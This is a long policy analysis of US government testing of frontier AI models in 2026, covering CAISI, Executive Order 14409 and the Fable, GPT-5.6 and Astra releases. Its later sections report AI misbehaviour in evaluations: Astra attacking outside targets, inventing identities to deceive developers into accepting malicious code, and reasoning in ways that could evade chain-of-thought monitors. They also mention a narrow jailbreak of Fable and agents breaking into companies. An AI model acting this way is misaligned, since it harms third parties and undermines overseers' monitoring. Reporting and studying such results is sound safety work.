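If the center began counting when it signed its first agreements in August 2024, it completed about two evaluations a month. Its annual budget of $10 million comes to roughly $17 million over those twenty months. That is only about $400,000 for each of the 40 evaluations, even before the center paid for writing standards and recruiting staff. So most of the evaluations were probably runs of existing automated tests, perhaps with some red-teaming. Few can have been uplift studies with volunteers, which cost far more. Companies may have reduced the cost by providing computing power, and other agencies by lending staff.

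The public has seen few of the results. Earlier sections describe five evaluations published from November 2024 to May 2026, covering Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, the DeepSeek models of 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the count includes all five, the center has published about one evaluation in eight. If it excludes the Chinese models, the center has published two, both during the Biden administration.

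By August 2026 the Wilson Center could add two more Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, to its list of CAISI's published evaluations. It took the publications as a sign that CAISI had a working evaluation program, which seems right. But it found no public evidence of how agencies use the findings when they buy AI or protect infrastructure, and suggested that the industry's own confusion about what benchmarks mean could explain this. That explanation is less convincing for an agency such as CISA, which can draw practical conclusions from a successful simulated attack on a company network.

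NIST also said that some of the evaluations covered state-of-the-art models "that remain unreleased", so companies were sharing models while they were still private, which is the main thing a voluntary program has to achieve. This does not mean that the tests kept any model from the public, since a model can be unreleased because its launch is a month away, because the company uses it only internally, or because it is too expensive to sell.

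The total of 40 evaluations is little evidence about safety without the results. Finding nothing serious would be reassuring only if the tests were good, since weak tests could miss serious problems. NIST could publish how many different models were tested, how many were tested before release, which subjects the tests covered, and how often another agency took part or a company made a fix. This information would not reveal test questions or company secrets, and the number of cases involving another agency would be the first public measure of what the taskforce does.

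### The announcement disappears

The announcement stayed online for three days. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) reports that NIST took it down on Friday 8 May. According to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, the link produced an error by the following Monday and later redirected to the center's home page. Spokespeople for the Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. A press-release copy preserves the original wording.

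In June the Hindustan Times, carrying a Wall Street Journal report, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that White House officials had told the center to remove the page while they completed an executive order on testing AI models. The Washington Post had already attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House, according to Uren. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported that the center's staff were not given a reason for the instruction. These accounts are compatible, since people who give an order often know more about its purpose than those who carry it out. They also fit the timing, because reports that the administration was considering a mandatory review of new models had appeared the day before the announcement. But the three reports may share sources, so they may not be independent confirmations.

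The page was awkward because it presented the Commerce Department as the government's established partner of five leading developers while officials were still arguing about who should test frontier models. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had proposed a new evaluation center within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. National-security officials pointed to Anthropic's Mythos, which had found thousands of unknown software flaws, and argued that intelligence agencies should examine such models before release. Commerce officials replied that companies would be less willing to cooperate with spy agencies, and that other countries would see the testing as a weapon.

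Uren thought the intelligence agencies should contribute their expertise but should not control model assessment, because AI raises problems well beyond cybersecurity. He did not mention the taskforce, which already roughly fits his recommendation, with a civilian chair and intelligence officials among its members. The deleted page was the fullest official description of how the taskforce contributes to evaluations.

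Removing the page does not seem to have ended the agreements. Microsoft had published its own account of its deal, and no company or official has said publicly that a deal lapsed. The Hindustan Times reported that the center was still evaluating models and coordinating with other agencies in June. It was far less clear how much the agreements would matter once the president's order created a second route for testing, a question Tom's Hardware had raised on the day the agreements were announced.

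## Executive Order 14409 and the NSA's classified cyber benchmark

On 2 June 2026, four weeks after the center announced its new agreements with developers, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second route for testing frontier models. He told the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to design a way for companies to submit models early. He gave NIST, the center's parent agency, an advisory role. He did not mention the center or the taskforce in the order, although the NSA and CISA belonged to the taskforce.

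Anthropic's Mythos was the main reason for the order. In April, Anthropic announced that the model was far better than others at cybersecurity tasks and would not be released to the public yet. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) described a month of worry among governments, banks and utility companies. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles led the response, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. Trump was due to sign an order in late May but canceled the signing at the last minute, saying he "didn't like certain aspects" and feared the order would weaken the US against China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly raised objections with him in person.

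An earlier draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days, and Trump cut this to 30. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the change because 90 days is longer than a product cycle. Few companies would volunteer for such a delay. But 30 days mostly suits automated tests, because red-teaming can take much longer.

### Who leads and who only advises

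Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), contains the testing provisions. Trump gave the treasury secretary, the defense secretary (acting through the NSA director), and the homeland security secretary (acting through the CISA director) 60 days to carry them out. They had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the national cyber director), the president's science and technology adviser, and the commerce secretary (through the NIST director), and to coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate".

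The lead agencies must consult NIST but can ignore its advice. Some coverage overstated NIST's role. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* listed NIST with the NSA and CISA as an agency required to build the benchmark.

The Treasury is a surprising choice, since it has no public record of testing AI models. Trump did not explain the choice, but banks were among the first to worry about Mythos, and the Treasury is the department that helps them with cybersecurity. He also put the Treasury in charge of a new "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", in which agencies and companies would find software flaws, verify them and coordinate patches.

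This made the order's group a second interagency body for testing AI, whose membership only partly overlaps the taskforce's. The NSA, CISA and NIST are in both. The Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health, which supply the taskforce's knowledge of nuclear weapons and biology, have no named role in Section 3. The Treasury was not a founding member of the taskforce, and NIST has not said whether the Treasury joined later.

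### The benchmark and the threshold

The lead agencies have to develop and maintain a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold past which a model is a "covered frontier model". The label does not ban anything. In Section 2, Trump asked CISA to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. He wanted defenders to have these models before attackers had anything similar.

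With any threshold on a test score, chance can put a model on the wrong side. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks and a model is covered if it solves 60. A model that would solve 55 percent of such tasks in the long run has a standard error of about 5 points on this test (√(0.55 × 0.45/99)), so it would reach 60 about one time in six. The NSA could reduce such mistakes by adding tasks or having an analyst closely review every model that scored near 60. The agency also has to elicit a model's full capabilities within a few days of getting access, which was hard even for the American and British institutes when they tested o1.

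The agencies also have to decide whether the threshold should move. If it stays fixed, almost every new flagship model will exceed it within a year or two, and the NSA will have to review them all. If it rises as the best models improve, a model that would have alarmed officials in 2026 could be released in 2028 without review. Trump's instruction to "maintain" the process allows for revisions, but nobody outside the government knows how the NSA would make them.

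The benchmark tests a model's hacking ability directly, whereas Biden's 2023 order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The number of operations is a crude measure, because a small, well-trained model may hack better than a large one. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a government benchmark that can measure when a model becomes dangerous is a sturdier basis for review. But a company cannot run a classified test on its own model, though it could count its computing operations before training finished. As the newsletter writer hightechir notes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by taking part.

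The order is unclear about who decides whether a model has passed the threshold. After describing the threshold, Trump wrote that "such a determination" belongs to the NSA director. Read literally, this means the director decides where the threshold lies. Most readers assume he also decides which models have passed it, which is the practical reading because only his agency and its partners will have the scores. Before deciding, he must consult the national cyber director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department. The list doesn't include the treasury secretary or anyone from the Commerce Department. NIST, which is part of Commerce, can therefore advise on how to build the test but has no stated role in deciding what the scores mean.

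### Thirty days before what

In the order, the review period of up to 30 days comes before the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports generally described it as coming before public release. These partners are organizations that get early access to find and fix weaknesses in important software and infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine noted the resemblance to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave vetted partners access to Mythos.

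The difference could be several months. Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of technology and Wall Street companies in April. The model was still not public when Trump signed the order, and that day Anthropic announced access for 150 more organizations. If the order had been in effect in the spring, the government's 30 days would have ended before the first partners got the model. Officials would have seen Mythos earlier than the news reports imply, but they might have tested a different version from the one the public eventually got.

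"Up to" also makes 30 days a maximum, so a company could offer three days and officials could only ask for more. In return, the government has to protect the company's secrets, guard against leaks by its own staff and accept limits on how it uses the model. It also works with the developer to choose the trusted partners.

Trump specified that none of this should be read as a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, argued that this concedes little, because a president cannot create such a requirement without authority from Congress, and courts would quickly stop one who tried. The clause still helps companies, because an official who demanded approval of a release would contradict the president's order.

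Critics doubted that the program would be voluntary in practice. hightechir argued that if the government helps decide who gets early access, companies have a commercial reason to cooperate. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called the framework "voluntary" in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made a similar charge, citing the government's June restrictions on two new models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Those restrictions are better evidence of compulsion than the incentives, since nothing in Section 3 penalizes a company for staying out.

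### One model on both routes

The table shows the timeline for a hypothetical company that has an agreement with the center and is about to finish a model that is very good at hacking. Day 0 is the public release. The company plans to give the model to trusted partners 30 days earlier, and it takes part in both routes as early as it can. The days for the order are based on its text and this schedule. NIST published no timetable for the agreements, so those entries show only what the agreements allow.

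| Day | Under Executive Order 14409 | Under the agreement with the center |
|---|---|---|
| Before −60 | The company asks whether its model is covered. The NSA runs the classified benchmark, with no stated time limit. | The company may hand over the model, often with reduced safeguards. |
| −60 | If the model is covered, the government's access of up to 30 days begins. | The center can test for cyber, biological and chemical capabilities. |
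| −60 to −30 | The company and officials choose trusted partners. | Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and taskforce members may give feedback. |
| −30 | The trusted partners get the model and start looking for flaws in their own systems. | The center can continue testing. |
| 0 | The public gets the model. | The public gets the model. |
| After 0 | The order provides for no further testing. | The center can test the model again. |

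The entry before day −60 shows a gap in the order. The government has to test a model to find out whether it is covered, but the 30-day limit and the promised protections apply to models already covered. Trump did not say whether the earlier testing counts toward the 30 days, or what protects a model that turns out not to qualify. The framework officials later wrote may settle both points. If it does not, a careful company would ask for a written agreement before the testing starts.

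Until day −30, the two routes duplicate much of each other's work. The center's tests and the NSA's benchmark both measure the same unreleased model's hacking ability, possibly both in a classified environment. The company has to prepare two copies or two sets of access and explain the model twice. The NSA could also be asked for the same expertise twice, once through the taskforce and once under the order.

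Some duplication is useful. If the center's public benchmarks and the NSA's secret one give conflicting results for a model, one has probably missed something. The agencies could also divide the work, with the center screening every model and the NSA running its benchmark only on the strongest. That would leave the NSA's specialists free for the cases that need them. But the agencies would have to share scores, and Section 3 does not require sharing them with the center. The duty Biden had imposed lapsed with NSM-25.

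### What the order leaves out

Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at virology would not become a covered frontier model, and its developer could follow the order without any government biologist seeing it. The same is true of chemistry, nuclear weapons and a model's ability to act on its own. The center's agreements and the taskforce remain the main federal route for testing in these areas, along with whatever members such as the Energy Department arrange for themselves.

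The order also leaves out safeguard testing, so the benchmark would not show whether a stranger could use the public version of a model to break into networks. That omission makes sense if the purpose is to decide which models defenders should get first, but it makes the benchmark less helpful to a company deciding whether its model is ready for the public. Business Standard noted that Trump gave no specifics on safety testing.

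Tying the review to a model's release leaves another gap, because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company uses it. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, noted that rogue AI agents had broken into real companies a few weeks before officials finished the framework. Some of these agents were running in a developer's own evaluation. The order lets companies submit models that are still under development, but gives them no reason to submit models they plan to keep for themselves.

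### A finished framework that stayed secret

The 60 days ran out on Saturday, 1 August. On Monday the White House announced that the framework was complete, and an official told reporters that the agencies had met the deadline, according to Stanciuc. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose the document, the measures it used or a starting date. The White House invited companies to a meeting on Tuesday to discuss the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

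Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from leaks. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three unnamed people familiar with the policy, who said it would focus on the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not apply to open-weight models. Later in August, ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) also reported that the White House had told leading developers about the exemption.

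The sources gave Dahlkamp and colleagues no reason for exempting open models. Officials may have exempted them because they were less capable than the best closed models at the time, or to avoid burdening American open models that compete with Chinese ones. A voluntary American program would also struggle to attract Chinese developers.

The exemption will be hard to defend on security grounds for long. The center estimated that the open-weight GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind American models in cyber ability. If the NSA's threshold is fixed, open models could pass it within months of the first closed ones. A trusted-partner stage would be especially valuable for open models because their developers cannot withdraw them after release. The exemption leaves testing of these models to the center.

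On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Bethesda, Maryland, that his agency wanted "access to all the models". He said it was in talks with several companies about carrying out the testing program. He did not say which companies were participating, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. ExecutiveGov reported that he also did not say whether the program was fully running or whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model.

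"All the models" is much more than the order provides, which is temporary access to covered models. A tester might want access to every model because it has to test a model before it knows whether the model is covered. But Kosiba was also talking about buying AI for the NSA's own work. ExecutiveGov said the access could involve using a model on the company's computers, running it inside a government facility, or using it to test the security of classified networks. In the last case, the NSA would be a customer rather than an evaluator. Kosiba's remarks don't show how much of the access he wanted for evaluating models and how much for the NSA's own use.

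By September one company, OpenAI, had said publicly that it had taken part in a review. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had submitted its new Astra model and found the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He also praised close work with the "safety institutes" in the US and Britain, so it is unclear from his remarks whether the NSA ran its benchmark, the center ran its tests, or both. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish results or disclose that a review took place. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework.

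The White House had still not done so by 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, among other things, whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters to the center because it ran several of its most detailed public evaluations with its British counterpart. If the framework forbids such sharing, companies might have to choose between the NSA's program and a joint test.

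### What Trump assigned in NSPM-11

Three days after the order, on 5 June, Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-11. He addressed it to the military, the intelligence agencies and others that use AI for national security, and most of it concerns getting AI to them faster. He told them to buy from several suppliers and to make sure that no company can switch off a system that troops depend on. These are the parts closest to testing, with deadlines counted from his signature:

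| Task | Who has to do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Plan enough secure computing, including a range for testing AI in national-security uses | The president's science adviser and budget director, with Defense, Energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA | 3 September 2026 |
| Form partnerships with willing companies to protect their most advanced AI, possibly including joint red-teaming | Defense, Energy, the director of national intelligence, and the NSA through its security center | 3 October 2026 |
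| Write a strategy for managing AI risks and a set of minimum security practices | The director of national intelligence, Defense and the NSA, with Homeland Security, Energy and the Treasury | 3 October 2026 |
| Standardize methods for testing AI in national security | Defense, through the NSA director, and the director of national intelligence | 3 October 2026 |

Unlike the cyber benchmark, the partnerships are meant to protect American AI from theft, including "malicious distillation attacks", in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's answers. Their red-teaming could therefore mean attacking a company's servers, although Trump did not limit it to that. The standard testing methods are also mainly for AI that agencies plan to use. An agency could learn from them that a model is reliable and secure enough for its analysts without learning whether the model would help a terrorist.

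NSPM-11 formally replaced NSM-25 but included no new version of Biden's plan for dividing the testing work. Executive Order 14409 covers the NSA's part of that plan. Trump did not reassign the nuclear, chemical and biological tests, the center's unclassified tests or the annual reports to the president. But he ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which may cover some of these tasks.

The Energy Department can continue testing without the old memorandum because Trump did not change agencies' legal authority, and the Atomic Energy Act makes the department responsible for nuclear secrets. NNSA no longer has a presidential instruction to test frontier models or a deadline for doing so. The taskforce was less affected because the memorandum did not create it. Its main public policy basis is now the center's mandate from Lutnick and the 2025 action plan.

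Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, which could affect Anthropic. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements," so an agency could stop buying a company's model for military use but keep paying to test it. This partly answers the question of whether testing Anthropic's models counted as using them.

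### Whether the NSA should lead

The NSA's main qualification is its experience breaking into networks, which should help it write harder tests than the public ones. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gold that the center lacked the staff and computing power of large technology companies for rigorous testing. The NSA's larger resources are an advantage when the government has a month to test a model.

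Business Standard reported that the NSA also continued working with Anthropic after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to remove the company from military work. This weakens the argument that companies will cooperate only with a civilian office, at least for companies with as much reason as Anthropic to want good relations with the government.

The Federation of American Scientists' October 2026 policy proposal, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. Outside experts cannot catch mistakes in the test, and a developer that disputes the decision has no independent finding to cite. The NSA shares formal responsibility for the benchmark with the Treasury and CISA, but the Treasury is unlikely to overrule it on a technical question.

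Setting and marking its own test is more worrying for the NSA than for many other institutions because the NSA has an interest in the result. A low threshold would bring it more models, and its deputy director has said he wants them all. The NSA may also end up using the models it judges. Its security center is the main source of technical expertise for a joint task force with US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, to run commercial models on top secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA and Cyber Command.

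One reply to this is that an agency planning to run a model on its own networks has a strong reason to find the model's flaws. Another is that a wrong label does limited damage under the order, since a covered model faces at most a month of government access and some negotiation over partners. The second reply depends on the program staying voluntary. If officials began using the label to hold back releases, an unreviewable mistake would harm the developer much more.

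The Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Defense Department have federally funded research and development centers assess models against the standard, with officials making the final decision. These centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, work for the government under long-term agreements. In response to the objection about delay, the federation noted that the centers already have defense contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. Using them would also address Representative Josh Gottheimer's complaint, reported by MeriTalk, that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. Gottheimer's bill would make NSA reviews mandatory.

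This would be a good way to catch technical errors. It would do less to counter the NSA's interest in the outcome, because the assessors would depend on money from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor working for the Energy Department or the center would be more independent of the NSA but might have less experience of cyberattacks.

Under the proposal, NIST would also consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners. This is easier than reforming the benchmark, because the criteria can be public without revealing any test questions. A bank that gets a covered model early can patch its systems before its competitors can patch theirs, and the order contains no rule that a rejected bank could cite to challenge the decision.

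The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing for members of Congress, raised other problems. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The order does not define "covered frontier model", relies on existing budgets, and leaves the resources and roles for building the benchmark unclear. Collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would also give hackers an attractive target.

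Some secrecy about the definition is reasonable. If the NSA published an exact threshold, a company could tune its model to score just below it, and foreign governments would learn what American experts find dangerous. But the NSA could describe the category in general terms, for example as models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software with little human help. NNSA did something harder when it wrote indicators for identifying conversations about nuclear weapons that Anthropic's uncleared staff could read.

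Low participation is harder to fix without Congress, and the leaked terms make it harder to measure because nobody has to disclose a review. Diana Kelley, the chief information security officer at Noma Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that voluntary security programs work only when they "create real accountability". She said programs for reporting software flaws became effective after organizations added clear ways to submit reports, timelines and legal protection for people who submitted them. The order limits how long the government has access and promises to protect companies' secrets, but it sets no deadline for the NSA to respond to developers.

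## Government tests and the release decisions of mid-2026

By the summer of 2026 the center had been testing models for almost two years, but no public document showed that a test had delayed a release. Three decisions between June and September are the most likely to provide such evidence.

| Model | What held it back | Who acted | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | A binding export control directive | Commerce Department | 12 June | 30 June |
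| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | A request to serve only approved customers | Two White House offices | About 25 June | 9 July |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | The company's own delay | OpenAI | Announced 7 August | 3 September |

### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 pm on 12 June it received a government letter that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, because export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen there as an export to that person's country. Anthropic presumably could not check every customer's citizenship in one evening, so it switched both models off for everyone.

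A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the US had used export controls this way.

The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the jailbreak turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

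Anthropic defended Fable by distinguishing a narrow jailbreak, which works for certain requests, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. It said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable, that every developer's safeguards have narrow ones, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop almost all releases in the industry. Officials could reply that a narrow jailbreak suggests wider ones exist, and that Fable's safeguards have more to hold back than GPT-5.5's, but they have not published their evidence. Testers could have largely settled the argument by running the same requests, and some harder ones, through both models. The center had the staff and access to do this, but there is no record that it did.

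The government had tested the models before the suspension. Anthropic said the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours red-teaming Fable's safeguards before launch. Anthropic did not name the US agency. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that Chris Fall, who led the center, received a briefing on the model's capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that the NSA had been testing Mythos in April, despite Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. None of these accounts mentions the taskforce or describes the center and the NSA as working together.

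Transformer attributes the suspension to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles, David Sacks and several business leaders. Lutnick appears to have had less influence, though his department signed the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, also took part in the discussions. The department therefore contained both the office with the legal power to act and the office with the test results, but nothing required the office with the legal power to consult the one with the results.

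Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, when the models were already offline. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The department ended the directive on 30 June, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, and AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the jailbreak had been dealt with. It is unclear whether the center checked the fix.

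The center's regular testing probably did not cause the suspension, since the tests came first and officials were apparently alarmed by a report of a jailbreak. But Anthropic did not say who wrote the document it reviewed and believed was the basis for the directive, so the center could conceivably have written it.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

Less than two weeks after the directive, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). An unnamed source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national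 security concerns* adds that officials reportedly also wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments got the model.

OpenAI's Sam Altman had discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick on 24 June. According to the same Axios report, Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The taskforce has a similar purpose, but accounts of the delay do not mention it and name only the center as a tester. An unnamed source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the center had done the testing and that OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions.

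OpenAI announced on the night of 7 July that it would release GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Axios reported that the administration had given it a "green light". A White House official objected that no permission was "required or granted", and that companies alone decide when to release models. The official was right about the law, since Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory approval. But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department force its main competitor to withdraw two models, so it had good reason to treat a government request as more than advice. Altman told employees that a staggered release was not the company's preferred approach.

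The center's testing probably affected the release date, since OpenAI waited for it. There is much less evidence that the results mattered. Altman had told employees in June that he hoped for a full release a "couple of weeks later", and it came on that schedule. Either the center found nothing serious, or OpenAI fixed what it found within those two weeks, or officials had decided on a short delay regardless of the results.

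### What the British testers found in Astra

OpenAI itself decided to hold back GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the level in its safety framework at which a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and promised to test the model with "relevant government agencies", which it did not name. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level and that the new safeguards were good enough for release. It did not name a government tester there either.

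OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model on 3 September, credits only one government body, UK AISI, in its sections on outside evaluations. The other evaluators are private organizations: Apollo Research tested for deception, SecureBio for biological risks and Irregular for hacking. Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on its test of attacks on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, the flagship version of GPT-5.6. The NSA's classified benchmark covers the same kind of attack, but its results could not appear in a public document. As the previous section described, Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra for government review, but he did not say who reviewed it. The taskforce does not appear in either of the two announcements or in the card's sections on outside evaluations.

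UK AISI built a new test for Astra, based on recent cases in which AI models had attacked real open-source projects. The testers gave Astra a very hard hacking challenge in a setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated everything Astra reached, so it could do no real damage. In 60 of 499 runs (12 percent), Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the challenge. In some runs it invented identities to deceive software developers and made useful contributions so that they would trust it and later accept malicious code. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

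The British result matters because OpenAI's own test of similar behavior had found no problem with Astra. OpenAI gave models its hardest hacking problems and planted a vulnerable server nearby that they were not supposed to attack. Sol attacked it in 55 percent of runs, but Astra never did. OpenAI warned that two planted services were limited evidence about other situations, and the British test found a situation where OpenAI's result for Astra did not hold.

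The British result has a weakness too, because Astra's written reasoning often raised the possibility that its surroundings were simulated. If the model attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, the test overstates the real-world danger. UK AISI was still investigating this when the card came out.

UK AISI also examined how easily people could monitor Astra by reading its written reasoning, a method OpenAI relies on to catch dangerous behavior. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that UK AISI estimated would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. When testers told the models how to write their reasoning, Astra complied in 93 percent of cases and Sol in 48 percent. A model that can reason without writing, or control what it writes, could hide more from a monitor. UK AISI had limited time and did not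 test whether Astra actually escapes monitoring.

OpenAI published these findings and released the model anyway, with automatic monitoring for unauthorized actions. It had already been strengthening this monitoring since its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, so there is no sign that the British results changed the release date. The case shows that a government tester can find what the developer's own tests miss and get the result published.

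### Why the center's findings don't appear

Transformer reports that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the center. The two institutes have an agreement to share research and testing, so the center may have known of the British findings or helped with them.

The usual explanation is money. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff. It counts about $15 million for the center this year, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year federal loan. The Associated Press reported an eightfold gap, presumably because it left out the loan. Extra staff matter most in red-teaming, where people have to keep attacking safeguards as developers repair them. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's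 own account, reports that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week since May of that year, with access to nonpublic tools.

A smaller staff should produce fewer findings, but not necessarily none. If UK AISI had six findings in the two documents and the center, with a third of the staff, found flaws at a third of the rate, the center would expect two findings and would have none about one time in seven (e⁻² ≈ 0.14). Chance and funding together could therefore explain the gap. The center's staff are also skilled enough to find serious flaws. Transformer rates them among the strongest technical staff in Washington, and the attack they devised against ChatGPT Agent in 2025 worked about half the time.

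Secrecy may explain some of the rest. The Congressional Research Service notes that the center's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. Those agreements did not prevent developers from crediting the center, however, since OpenAI publicly credited it in 2025 for finding flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The June order to stop publishing model assessments may explain why OpenAI did not credit the center for GPT-5.6, but it is a weaker explanation for Anthropic, which released its models early that month. The order was evidently not absolute, since the center still published two assessments in July.

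The two institutes may also have been doing different work. A developer's list of vulnerabilities records ways around its safeguards, so if the center spent its time measuring what the models could do, it would have had scores to report and few vulnerabilities. This is plausible because most of its published work before 2026 consisted of such measurements.

The center's lack of influence is a good explanation for the Fable decision but not for the missing credits. Transformer points out that neither agencies nor companies have any legal duty to listen to the center. But UK AISI has no direct regulatory power either, and a developer will usually fix a serious flaw whoever finds it. Staff numbers and the type of testing probably explain most of the difference in the documents, with secrecy mattering more after June.

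Congress is mainly working on the center's funding. The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorize $20 million a year, the most that House budget rules allow. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorize $100 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected that $20 million would let the center do much the same work slightly better. Neither amount would by itself require cabinet secretaries to review the center's test results.

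### Sidelined, or advising out of sight

Transformer concludes that the center "has been sidelined" and was only peripherally involved in both the Fable and GPT-5.6 decisions. Its strongest evidence is Politico's list of the officials who weighed in on Anthropic's models, which includes the national cyber director, the treasury and commerce secretaries and several White House aides, but nobody from the center. Transformer wants a stronger center, so it has a reason to stress the neglect, but the sequence of events in June supports its account.

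The opposite reading is that the center's technical advice mattered, but out of public view. Its testing was the last known step before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, and Fall's meetings with Anthropic came two weeks before the government lifted its directive. Transformer itself reports that the center is expected to have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards for AI models. The effects of useful advice are also hard to see, because a developer that fixes a flaw before launch has little to announce, and officials who deny that they approve releases are unlikely to say that a test led them to approve one.

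For GPT-5.6, both accounts can be true. The center could have done all the testing while others decided whether to ask for a delay and when to end it. Showing that the center's advice influenced decisions would require a case where officials or a company changed course after a particular result, and the public record of these three releases contains none. For Fable, the evidence favors Transformer's account, at least on the decision to suspend access. The decision to restore access is less clear, because the center was at least involved by then.

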